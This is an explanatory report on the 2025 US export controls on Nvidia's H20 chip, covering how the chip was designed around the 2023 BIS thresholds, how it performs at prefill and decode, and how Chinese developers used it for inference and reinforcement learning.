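# The 2025 US controls on Nvidia's H20 chip and the limits of technical advice

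## What is the H20, and which US rules was it built to satisfy?

The H20 is a data center AI chip that Nvidia developed in 2023 for sale in China. US export rules had just closed the Chinese market to Nvidia's faster chips, so Nvidia set the H20's computing speed slightly below the level that required a license. Nvidia could sell the chip in China without a license for more than a year, until the US government began requiring one in April 2025. In July the government said that sales could resume, and in August it made the licenses conditional on receiving 15 percent of the revenue. The chip did not change between April and August, so the case can help show how much such decisions depend on technical analysis and how much on trade bargaining and industry lobbying.

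### Training, inference and memory

Developers use AI chips to train models and to run them. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Running the finished model is called inference, and it has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Decode often leaves a chip's arithmetic circuits idle, unlike training and prefill, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every new token. Its speed then depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second it can move between its memory and its processors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, which fills 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Memory that delivers 2 terabytes a second, as in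 Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020, can supply those 140 gigabytes about 14 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 14 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. The Chinese AI developer StepFun (2025), in *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable*, ranks decode as more expensive per token than either prefill or training because the chip reaches so little of its peak speed during decode.

Most of that bandwidth comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor in the same package. Microscopic wires through the silicon connect the stacked layers, as *Design of an energy aware petaflops class high performance cluster* (2023) explains in describing an early Nvidia chip with HBM. Large models also need many chips working together, so the speed of the links between chips matters too. Nvidia calls its links NVLink.

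The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers export controls. An export license is its permission for a shipment that the rules would otherwise forbid. BIS usually sets license requirements in published rules, but it can also impose one immediately on a named company by sending it an is-informed letter, as it did for the H20 in April 2025.

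### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) issued its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. It argued that China was using advanced computing to modernize its military, design weapons, including nuclear weapons, and monitor its citizens. The rule required a license for any chip with both a computing speed of 4,800 or more and a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more to and from other chips. Computing speed was measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. BIS said it would review most applications for China under a presumption of denial.

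Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

The 600-gigabyte count covered transfers to and from chips "other than volatile memories", so it excluded HBM, which is volatile memory. The drafters had therefore considered memory traffic and left it out, and that exclusion mattered a good deal later.

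A chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia had to get under just one of them. It kept the computing speed and slowed the links, turning the A100 into the A800 and the next-generation H100 into the H800. The H800 could perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 15,824 on the speed measure. That was more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could still sell it in China without a license. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China* calls the H800 only a minor downgrade from the H100.

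BIS reached much the same conclusion. When it revised the rule in October 2023, it explained that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training, as Export Compliance Daily reported. Technical advice contributed directly to this revision. BIS answered 43 public comments on the 2022 rule and wrote that it had worked extensively with its Technical Advisory Committees, through which it consults industry, to revise the chip limits (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

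The new rule dropped the limit on links between chips altogether. In its place BIS used two measures:

- Total processing performance (TPP) is the old speed measure under a new name: trillions of operations per second times bit length. Where a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Many chips can also skip zeros in the data, a trick known as sparsity that doubles the advertised speed, but the rule uses the ordinary "dense" figure.
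- Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters.

The rules regulate density because, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a buyer could otherwise match one restricted chip with a larger number of smaller ones, each under the speed limit. A small chip that packs a lot of computing into its area has a high density, so the density measure covers it.

The A800 and H800 both exceeded 4,800, and with the link condition gone they had no way out. Nvidia needed another chip for China.

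### The compliance arithmetic

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Multiplying 148 by the bit length, 16, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the chip then performs twice as many operations per second, 296 trillion.

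The density depends on the chip's area. Tom's Hardware describes the H20 as cut-down H100 silicon, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the area of the H100's die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, as 814 square millimeters. Using that area for the H20 gives a density of 2,368 / 814, or about 2.9.

The 2023 rule sets four tests, and a chip that meets any one of them falls under the control:

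- TPP of 4,800 or more, at any density. The H20 has about half that.
- TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more. The H20 is fast enough to meet the first part, but its density is about half the figure in the second.
- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. Here the H20's density does fall in the range. Only its TPP keeps it out, by 32 points, or 1.3 percent.
- TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The H20's TPP qualifies, and its density falls short by about 9 percent.

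So the chip falls below the speed threshold in the third test and the density threshold in the fourth. The speed threshold of 2,400 corresponds to 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Nvidia designed the H20 to perform just under that, at 148 trillion.

The H20's margin under the density limit comes partly from the size of the H100's die. The rule counts "all die area" of the logic silicon, which on a plain reading includes circuits that Nvidia has switched off, so disabling cores lowers the TPP without reducing the area. A new design with the same TPP on less than 740 square millimeters would have reached a density of 3.2 and needed a license. A faster chip was not practical either, because above a TPP of 2,400 the density must stay below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon, nearly twice the area of the H100's die.

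BIS issued the rule on October 17, 2023. On November 9, eight days before it took effect, the research firm SemiAnalysis published the H20's specifications in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures, and reported that it already had samples and would begin mass production within a month. They also wrote that one of the new China chips was more than 20 percent faster than the H100 in inference.

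"Circumvent" is a strong word for designing a chip within limits that BIS had published to two decimal places. According to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, held that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China below the top tier. For data-center chips that met only the third or fourth test, BIS let exporters use a license exception, Notified Advanced Computing, which requires advance notice to BIS instead of a license application. The H20 did not need this exception because it fell into a lower entry on the control list, which covers any chip above 8 trillion operations per second and requires a license for destinations such as Iran and North Korea, but not for ordinary customers in China.

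The one exception was the supercomputer end-use rule, which since 2022 had required a license for otherwise uncontrolled chips bound for a supercomputer in China. So an H20 sale to a Chinese buyer could require a license, depending on what the buyer meant to build with it.

### What Nvidia cut and what it kept

The table compares the H20 with the H800, which it replaced in China, and with the H100 and H200, which Nvidia sold elsewhere. The H800's speed and bandwidth come from StepFun. Its memory size comes from *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025), which tested a plug-in-card version with slower memory than the server version listed here. The memory and link figures for the H100 and H200 come from Nvidia's product pages. Those pages advertise 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, so the table gives half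 that.

| Chip | Computing speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | TPP | Memory size | Memory bandwidth | Chip-to-chip bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | below 600 GB/s |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

The H20 has only 15 percent of the computing speed of the H100 or H800, but it has a fifth more memory than the H100 and about a fifth more memory bandwidth. Its links to other chips run at the full 900 gigabytes per second, because the 2023 rule removed the limit that had slowed the H800's. A Chinese company that bought H800s in the summer of 2023 and H20s a year later would have lost most of its computing speed per chip but gained memory, memory bandwidth and link speed.

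TPP counts operations, and density divides them by area. Neither formula includes memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could add as much of it as it liked without bringing the chip any closer to a license requirement. Nvidia later added some in a variant called the H20-3e. *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) lists the variant with 4.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, equal to the H200's, and the same 148 trillion operations per second as the original H20, so its TPP is also 2,368.

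US policy on memory was inconsistent. In December 2024 the government put export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the ban applies to HBM as a stand-alone good. Chinese chipmakers ran short of HBM for their own designs, while Chinese buyers could get the H20, with 96 gigabytes of HBM in every chip, without a license.

The 2022 and 2023 rules mainly targeted training, for which raw computing speed is a reasonable first measure, and by that measure the H20 is a weak chip. The missing term was therefore not necessarily a blunder. How much the omission matters depends on the importance of inference, particularly decode.

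### The events of 2025

Chinese companies at first showed little interest in Nvidia's export chips. That changed in early 2025, when they reportedly began ordering more H20s to run the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*. Buyers may also have feared that the new Trump administration would restrict the chip. The main dates after that are these:

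- April 9: The US government informs Nvidia (2025) that it needs a license to export the H20 to China. On April 14 it adds that the requirement will hold indefinitely, as Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reports.
- July: The administration assures Nvidia that it can resume H20 shipments. Its rival AMD gets the same assurance for a comparable chip, the MI308.
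- August: The government agrees to issue the licenses in exchange for 15 percent of the two companies' revenue from these sales in China.
- August 21: Reuters reports that Nvidia has told its suppliers to stop producing the H20. By Becher's account, Beijing had warned Chinese companies that the chip might contain a backdoor, which Nvidia denied.
- September: China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, bars domestic technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips.
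- December 8: The Trump administration announces that it will allow sales of the H200 to China, a chip with more than six times the H20's computing speed.

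## How well does the H20 run AI models?

The H20 runs models anywhere from slightly faster than the H100 to less than a sixth as fast, depending mainly on how many requests it serves at once. In early 2025, advocates of tighter controls mostly cited one figure, that the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. That is about right for small batches of requests, but wrong for large batches and for prefill (processing the prompt) at any batch size.

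### Why decode waits for memory

To produce a token, a chip multiplies the numbers that represent the latest token by nearly all the model's parameters. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, and a 16-bit parameter fills two bytes. A chip serving a single request therefore performs two operations for every two bytes it reads, or one operation per byte. This ratio is called arithmetic intensity.

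The H20 can perform 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 4.0 trillion bytes per second from memory, which is 37 operations per byte. The H100 can perform 989 trillion operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte. Both chips can do far more operations per byte than a single request needs, so when they handle one request at a time, they spend nearly all their time waiting for memory. The H20 has the faster memory.

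Batching raises the number of operations per byte read, because the chip reads each parameter once and applies it to one token from every request in the batch. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese technology company ByteDance and Peking University, gives the general rule. Multiplying a batch of *b* tokens by a matrix of *h* × *n* parameters takes 2*bhn* operations and reads 2*hn* bytes. On a chip with computing speed *F* and memory bandwidth *B*, the arithmetic takes 2*bhn*/*F* seconds and the reading takes 2*hn*/*B*. The arithmetic takes longer once *b* exceeds *F*/*B*, which is 37 requests on the H20 and 295 on the H100.

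If a chip can read and calculate at the same time, each step lasts as long as the slower of the two jobs. The H20's speed relative to the H100 then depends on the batch size as follows:

- Up to 37 requests, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the H20 is 4.0 / 3.35 = 1.19 times as fast.
- Between 37 and 295 requests, the H20 has run out of computing speed while the H100 still gains from every added request. The ratio is 148 / (3.35 × *b*), or about 44 / *b*, so the two chips draw level at 44 requests.
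- Above 295 requests, computing speed limits both, and the ratio settles at 148 / 989 = 0.15.

The table gives calculated speeds for a model with 13 billion parameters, which take up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits each. These are upper limits because they count only the time spent reading the parameters.

| Requests in the batch | H20, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second | H20 relative to H100 |
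|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 129 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 2,460 | 2,060 | 1.19 |
| 37 | 5,690 | 4,770 | 1.19 |
| 64 | 5,690 | 8,250 | 0.69 |
| 128 | 5,690 | 16,500 | 0.35 |
| 295 or more | 5,690 | 38,000 | 0.15 |

Storing the parameters at 8 bits does not change the thresholds. Each byte then holds a whole parameter and supports two operations per request instead of one, but both chips also calculate twice as fast. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) puts the 8-bit balance at about 74 operations per byte for the H20 and 590 for the H100, which again gives thresholds of 37 and 295 requests.

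The H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast as the H20 at prefill, because a chip applies each parameter to all the tokens of the prompt together. A prompt of 4,000 tokens therefore has roughly the intensity of a batch of 4,000 requests, far beyond either threshold. Liu calculates that a prompt of 8,192 tokens requires about 606 trillion operations on a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion parameters per token. At half their peak 8-bit speed, sixteen H20s take 256 milliseconds to process it and sixteen H100s take 38, and the user waits that long before the first word appears.

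### The key-value cache

The chip also has to read the key-value cache, which stores data about earlier tokens that the model uses to process each new one. Requests in a batch share the model's parameters, but each has its own cache. Batching therefore does not raise the intensity of attention, the part of the model that uses the cache, as Zhu and colleagues point out. In the traditional design, attention performs about one operation per byte of cache at any batch size, so the H20 keeps its 1.19-fold advantage there.

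The cache also takes up memory, which limits the batch size. Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model from Meta, has 40 layers, and each stores two sets of 5,120 numbers per token. At 16 bits that is 0.82 megabytes per token, or about 1.6 gigabytes for a request of 2,000 tokens. The parameters take up another 26 gigabytes, which leaves room for about 32 such requests on an H100 and about 42 on an H20. The H100 therefore runs out of memory well before the batch is large enough for its computing speed to be an advantage. At those batch sizes, memory bandwidth limits the H20 to about 1,770 tokens a second and the H100 to about 1,370, which makes the H20 about 30 percent faster.

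The H200 gives some idea of what memory alone can do, since it has the H100's computing speed with 43 percent more bandwidth and 76 percent more memory. In SemiAnalysis' benchmark comparison, *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200*, the H200 delivers 79 percent more tokens a second per chip than the H100 (3,310 against 1,848) when each user receives 38 tokens a second, and 115 percent more when each user receives 58. Both gains are well above the difference in bandwidth, probably because the extra memory also makes room for larger batches. The H20 would gain less output from larger batches because it reaches its computing limit much sooner.

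Long contexts enlarge each request's cache, so fewer requests fit in a batch. On a traditional model, this helps the H20 because computing speed matters less. Developers have since worked to shrink the cache, and when it is small, the batch can grow until computing speed matters again.

### Where the 20 percent figure came from

Nvidia had not started mass production of the H20 when Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published the figure in November 2023, and it seems to have come from a calculation. LongPort's *Compared to the H100, how does the performance of NVIDIA's AI chips*, a translated summary on an investment platform, attributes it to Patel's "LLM performance comparison model". The summary reports that the H20's peak output was 20 percent higher than the H100's at a "moderate" batch size, and that its delay between tokens was 25 percent lower at a small one.

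LongPort is a weak source (it misspells Patel's name), and it does not give a number for "moderate". By the arithmetic above, a 20 percent lead requires a batch of at most about 37, unless the H20 was also using its extra memory to hold more requests than the H100.

LongPort says the H20 has a lower delay because a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits, runs on one H20 but needs two H100s. The need for a second H100 is plausible, since the parameters fill 70 gigabytes and leave an H100 only 10 gigabytes for the cache and everything else. The effect on delay is less obvious. If each H100 handles half of every layer, the two have a combined memory bandwidth of 6.7 terabytes per second, and on bandwidth alone they would easily beat one H20. The H20 has the lower delay if the H100s hold different layers and work in turn, or if they lose a lot of time exchanging data.

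Others repeated the claim, at first with its conditions and later without them. In March 2025, Somala gave both numbers in *Ban the H20* and tied them to small batches. Somala also warned that DeepSeek's compressed attention makes short and medium contexts depend more on computing speed, which favors chips like the H100. A month later, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, published *The H20 Problem*, which calls the H20 "20% faster than the H100" at inference without mentioning batch size. This presents a modeled result for some batch sizes as a general property of the chip. The footnote cites the SemiAnalysis article and adds that the H100 is much better for pre-training.

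A direct test of single chips gave the H20 a smaller lead. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Performance Analysis of NVIDIA H20 and L20 AI Inference Chips* reports that the H20 ran Llama 2 13B 1.1 times as fast as the H100 and 1.8 times as fast as the A100. These results are for 16 bits and a batch of 16, averaged over three combinations of input and output length. Users waited longer for the first token on the H20 and then received about 57 tokens a second. The article gives no raw data, so it should not carry much weight, but the result is about what one would expect from a decode lead of up to 19 percent, partly offset by slow prefill.

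### DeepSeek's compressed attention

The calculation so far fits older models best. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which contributed much to the demand for H20s in early 2025, differ from Llama 2 in two ways that have opposite effects on the result.

One is the compressed attention that Somala mentioned, known as multi-head latent attention. Attention has many "heads", each of which detects different relations among the tokens. In the traditional design, each head caches its own data. DeepSeek's 128 heads instead share one compressed record of 576 numbers per token in each layer. At 16 bits per number, that is 1,152 bytes per layer, or about 70 kilobytes per token across 61 layers, which is the figure Liu uses. Llama 2 13B needs nearly twelve times as much cache per token, although DeepSeek's models have about fifty times as many parameters.

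The tradeoff is more arithmetic per byte. Each head uses 1,152 operations to compare its query with all 576 numbers, and another 1,024 to combine 512 of them into its output. For 128 heads, that makes 278,528 operations on 1,152 bytes, or about 240 per byte.

If one chip handles all 128 heads, the work far exceeds the H20's limit of 37 operations per byte but stays just under the H100's limit of 295. The H20 then runs this part of the model at about 0.18 times the H100's speed. If eight chips handle 16 heads each, every chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but still reads the whole record. That gives about 30 operations per byte, which is below the H20's limit, and the H20 runs at 1.19 times the H100's speed.

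Splitting the heads wastes memory, however, because each chip needs its own copy of the cache. Liu calculates that sixteen H20s with contexts of 8,192 tokens can hold about 70 requests if they split the heads, and about 644 if each request's cache stays on a single chip. An operator that wants to serve many users will therefore keep each cache on one chip, and in that layout the H20's weak computing speed limits attention.

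Even the split layout may not reach its theoretical speed. The matrix instructions on Nvidia chips of this generation work on blocks of at least 64 rows, and a chip with 16 heads can fill only a quarter of a block. The arithmetic on the empty rows is wasted, which raises the effective load from 30 operations per byte to about 120, above the H20's limit again. *FlashMLA-ETAP* (2025) proposes rearranging the calculation so that the tokens of the context fill the rows instead of the heads. On the H20, with 64,000-token contexts and a batch of 16, the new code ran 2.78 times as fast as FlashMLA, an existing program for the same calculation, and about five times as fast as two more general attention programs. These gains are in attention only, so the whole model speeds up by less. An H100 would gain less from the change, since 120 operations per byte is well within its limit.

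The other difference helps the H20. DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts. Most of their parameters are in groups called experts, and each token uses only a few of these, 8 out of 256 per layer in V3 and R1. Liu gives the share of experts that a batch of *B* requests uses as 1 − (1 − 8/256)^*B*, assuming the model spreads its tokens evenly. For 64 requests, that is 87 percent. The chips therefore have to read most of the model at every step, but the average expert processes only two tokens, so the intensity stays very low.

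Liu estimates that this raises the point at which the H20's computing speed becomes the limit from 37 requests to about 670. The arithmetic of compressed attention lowers that point to about 225 requests at 8,192 tokens of context. That is more than the 70 requests that fit in memory with split heads, but fewer than the 644 that fit when each cache stays on one chip. These figures are calculations that Liu had not yet tested against measured serving speeds.

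### DeepSeek-R1 on H20 servers

The Chinese financial technology company Ant Group runs H20s on a very large scale. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company serves DeepSeek-R1 on the 96-gigabyte version, using the open-source program SGLang. Prefill runs on single servers with eight H20s each, and decode on pairs of servers. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, a server reaches 16,500 input tokens a second in prefill or 5,700 output tokens a second in decode.

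The decode speed per chip rises with the batch as the theory predicts, steeply at first and then hardly at all:

| Requests per chip | Output tokens per second per chip | Ant's limit on time per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 to 52 | none given |
| 12 | 423 | 30 ms |
| 32 | 675 | 50 ms |
| 48 | 714 | 70 ms |

Increasing the batch size by half, from 32 to 48 requests, raises output by only 6 percent. Zhang and colleagues write that computation and communication are both near saturation by that point. With batches of 64 or 128, the H20 would exceed Ant's time limits.

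Tests of speculative decoding show the limit of the chip's spare computing capacity. This technique guesses several tokens ahead and has the model check them together, which requires extra arithmetic but little extra reading from memory. With one request per chip, longer guesses raised the speed from 43 to 52 tokens a second because the arithmetic circuits had been idle. With 32 requests, they lowered it from 675 to 554.

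The table below compares Ant's results with two others for DeepSeek models. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports the H800 figures, which come from DeepSeek's own deployment and exclude input tokens that the system had already processed and stored. The H100 figures come from a 96-chip test in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), with the per-server results divided by the eight chips in each server.

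| Chip | Prefill, input tokens per second per chip | Decode, output tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,060 | 714 |
| H800 | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H100 | 6,540 | 2,790 |

In decode, the H20 reaches 39 percent of the H800's speed and 26 percent of the H100's, far from being 20 percent faster. But the setups differ. The H100 test used prompts of 2,000 tokens, about half the length of Ant's, and the H800 figure comes from a working service, not a benchmark. A fair test would probably change the percentages quite a lot, but it is unlikely to close a gap this large, because all three operators were trying to get as much output as possible from each chip, and the H20 does worst with large batches.

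The H20 is faster at prefill than its specifications suggest. They imply 15 percent of the speed of the other two chips, but in these results it reaches 51 percent of the H800's speed and 32 percent of the H100's. R1 requires roughly 74 billion operations per token, two for each of the 37 billion parameters it uses. At 2,060 tokens a second, the H20 is working at about half its 8-bit peak, compared with about 15 percent for the H800 and 24 percent for the H100. Faster arithmetic circuits are harder to use fully, so some of the computing speed that Nvidia removed from the H20 would have gone unused.

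### What the output costs

Per chip, the H20 is well behind the H800 in large-scale serving, but it is also much cheaper. Zhu and colleagues list purchase prices relative to another Nvidia chip, the L20, of 1.85 for the H20 and 5.28 for the H800. At those prices, an H20 needs only 35 percent of an H800's output to match it on output for the money. It narrowly exceeds that level in decode, at 39 percent, and comfortably exceeds it in prefill, at 51 percent.

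This comparison is rough and covers only the chips. A company that needs two or three H20s in place of one H800 also needs more servers, network equipment and floor space. LongPort gives the H20's rated power as 400 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. At the decode speeds in the table, the H20 still uses a bit more than twice as much energy per token, assuming that both chips draw their rated power.

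The H20's memory bandwidth is cheap relative to its computing speed. At the prices in *MegaScale-Infer*, it provides 3.4 times as much bandwidth per dollar as an H800 but only 43 percent as much computing speed. ByteDance's system therefore divides each layer of the model between two kinds of chip. H20s handle attention, which needs memory, and L40S chips handle the experts. The L40S is a cheaper Nvidia chip with slow memory and more than four times the H20's computing speed per dollar. Each expert receives requests from many attention chips together, so it works on batches large enough to keep the L40S busy.

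Zhu and colleagues tested this with three mixture-of-experts models of 132 to 317 billion parameters. They used real requests from ByteDance's services, with a median of 571 input and 159 output tokens, and allowed 150 milliseconds per output token. The mixed system produced up to 3.24 times as much decode output per unit of chip cost as vLLM and up to 1.86 times as much as TensorRT-LLM, two widely used serving programs. Mixing chips doesn't account for all of this gain, since ByteDance's software already did 1.28 to 1.90 times as well as TensorRT-LLM on a cluster with only one type of chip. The two standard programs also did better on H20s than on L40S chips, because the L40S has slow links between chips and too little memory to hold these models on one server.

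### Newer models in 2026

Operators were still making the H20 run models faster in 2026. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes a system, built with engineers from Ant Group, for running a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as R1. The system runs prefill on the 96-gigabyte H20 and decode on a later version with 141 gigabytes. With prompts of about 4,000 tokens and 32 requests per chip, the starting configuration of 32 chips produced 320 output tokens a second per chip. Better software raised that to 703 on the same chips, and a group of 16 chips reached 760 per chip.

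One server of eight H20s produced up to 271 tokens a second for a single request. LMSYS compares this with a speed of 383.7 tokens a second, reported by another source, for Nvidia's B300, which is one generation newer. The B300 was only 1.42 times as fast, although it has about 46 times the H20's peak computing speed at the precisions in use and 1.67 times its memory bandwidth.

That is much closer to the bandwidth ratio than to the computing ratio, as the theory predicts for a batch of one. This doesn't prove the theory, because the two results come from different setups and speculative decoding accounts for much of the H20's speed. With the model spread over two servers, the H20s generated 38 tokens a second without speculative decoding and 150 to 174 with it.

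DeepSeek released its newer model, V4-Pro, with 4-bit parameters as well as 8-bit ones, but the H20 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. It can store parameters at 4 bits and calculate at 8, which halves the parameter data it has to read but not the arithmetic. On a model without experts, computing speed would then become the limit at a batch size of about 18 instead of 37.

Prefill remains slow for very long prompts. LMSYS reports that prefill took 43.7 seconds for a prompt of one million tokens on four servers with a total of 32 H20s. A prompt of about 4,000 tokens took 0.57 seconds on two servers.

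### Which workloads suit the chip

The H20 is strongest when it generates long answers for a few users at a time, or when long contexts fill its memory before the batch gets large. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) reports that customers pay extra for "fast modes" with quicker output, so there is a market for this kind of service. But the full 19 percent advantage is hard to achieve when a model needs many chips. Liu estimates that for a single request on sixteen H20s, reading the parameters takes 0.6 milliseconds per token, while communication delays between the chips, which faster memory does little to reduce, take 4.0 milliseconds.

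The H20 is middling at serving a large mixture-of-experts model to many users. Each chip produces perhaps a quarter to two-fifths as much output as an H100 or H800, but its low price makes up for much of the difference.

The H20 is weak at prefill, the processing of input, so it performs poorly when the input is long and the answer short, as when a model searches documents or reads a lot of code to change a few lines. Ordinary requests also need substantial prefill. At Ant's measured speeds, a request with 4,096 input and 1,536 output tokens occupies one H20 for 2.0 seconds of prefill and 2.2 seconds of decode, the generation of output. Ant therefore runs two eight-chip prefill servers for every sixteen-chip decode group, so half of the H20s it uses for R1 do prefill. Storing prompts that users send repeatedly reduces the amount of prefill needed, and DeepSeek's own service avoided 56 percent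 of its prefill this way.

Training is the worst case on paper, because computing speed limits it almost throughout, although newer training methods include a large amount of decode.

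## How much did the H20 matter to Chinese AI developers?

Available estimates suggest the H20 provided about two-thirds of the computing speed and more than nine-tenths of the memory bandwidth that China gained from new Nvidia and Huawei chips in 2024. Chinese companies used it to run their models for users and to test cheaper ways of training them. There is little evidence that anyone used it for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast collection of text.

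### How inference feeds into training

In pre-training the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens together, much as it does in prefill, and computing speed matters most. In reinforcement learning, which developers use later to improve a model's reasoning, the model attempts a problem many times, writing each attempt one token at a time. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The updated model then tries again, so each round begins with a large inference job.

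As models learn to reason, they tend to write longer answers, which leave room for fewer requests in a batch. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *StreamRL* that the time spent generating attempts therefore rises faster during training than the time spent learning from them.

Zhong and colleagues at Peking University and StepFun trained a 7-billion-parameter model on coding and mathematics problems, using 32 H20s to generate attempted solutions and H800s to update the model's parameters. For the same hardware cost, this setup processed 1.23 to 1.31 times as many attempts per second as one that used only H800s.

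The H20s and H800s were in separate data centers. After each round, the H800s sent the new parameters to the H20s, which took less than 10 seconds, or under 2 percent of the round, even for a model with 72 billion parameters. This arrangement suits China, where many supposed 10,000-chip clusters are collections of disconnected chips in different places, according to an Alibaba Cloud researcher cited by Somala. Such a collection works poorly for pre-training, in which the chips constantly exchange data, but it can still generate attempts.

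In *AReaL-Hex*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), from Ant Group and two universities, compared three clusters of roughly equal cost: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and a mix of 24 each. They trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. Per dollar, the H20 was 2.72 times as good as the H800 at generating attempted solutions, while the H800 was 3.12 times as good as the H20 at updating the models' parameters. Their full system, running on mixed chips, trained models 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as existing software did on a single type of chip with the same budget.

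In the study, an H800 cost 2.85 times as much as an H20. With prices removed, those results show that one H20 generated attempts about 95 percent as fast as one H800 but updated parameters only about 11 percent as fast, which is below the 15 percent that the specifications imply. Yan and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the difficulty of training on many weak chips.

Attempts by AI agents are a harder case for the H20. An agent works in turns: it takes an action, such as running some code, reads the result and decides what to do next. Every result is new input, so a task with many turns involves a lot of prefill. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollArt*, a study from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. They used a model with 8 billion parameters and two kinds of task:

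- On mathematics problems with fewer than five turns and long chains of reasoning, the H20s needed only 49 to 79 percent of the H800s' time.
- On a game with 20 to 100 turns, the H800s needed as little as 53 percent of the H20s' time.

Software engineering tasks, with 30 to 50 turns, are in the second group. The H20 is the wrong inference chip for many agents, although Somala is probably right that agents are one reason inference chips as a whole matter more than they used to.

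All three studies used the same price ratio of 2.85, so their results on cost are not fully independent. If strong demand had made H20s more expensive relative to H800s, the cost advantage would have shrunk in all three. The experiments were also small, with at most 88 H20s and mostly modest models, so they don't show how many H20s the companies used to train their commercial products. But engineers at StepFun, Ant Group and Alibaba did have H20s for this work and thought the combination worth developing software for. Gao and colleagues describe H800s for training and H20s for decode as a typical arrangement.

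By late 2026, reinforcement learning could use far more chips to generate attempts than to learn from them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes jobs configured for up to 1,920 chips for training and 8,576 for inference, more than four times as many. These figures illustrate the proportions but aren't evidence about H20s.

Inference also contributes to training through synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Somala describes a loop in which a reasoning model writes good solutions, developers train a base model on them, and the improved base model is then used to build a better reasoning model. Automated research would increase demand for inference chips, because the models that design experiments run on them. It would also require more training chips to run the experiments, so a country with plenty of H20s and few H800s would soon run short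 of H800s.

### Did Tencent train Hunyuan-Large on H20s?

The most prominent claim that a Chinese company trained a leading model on H20s concerns Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent released in November 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 389 billion parameters, of which it uses 52 billion per token. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) said that Tencent had trained it on H20s and took this as evidence that better software had reduced the value of the export controls.

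Gupta and colleagues rely mainly on the README, the guide that Tencent published with the model's code, which they write explicitly names H20s as the chips used for training. But in the copy on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the words "Tested on H20" appear in the instructions for fine-tuning, which means adapting the finished model with a small amount of additional data. The guide gives a minimum of 32 H20s for full fine-tuning and 8 for a method that changes only a small set of added parameters. For serving the model at 16-bit precision, it lists sixteen "H800 or H20 GPUs", which suggests that Tencent had both.

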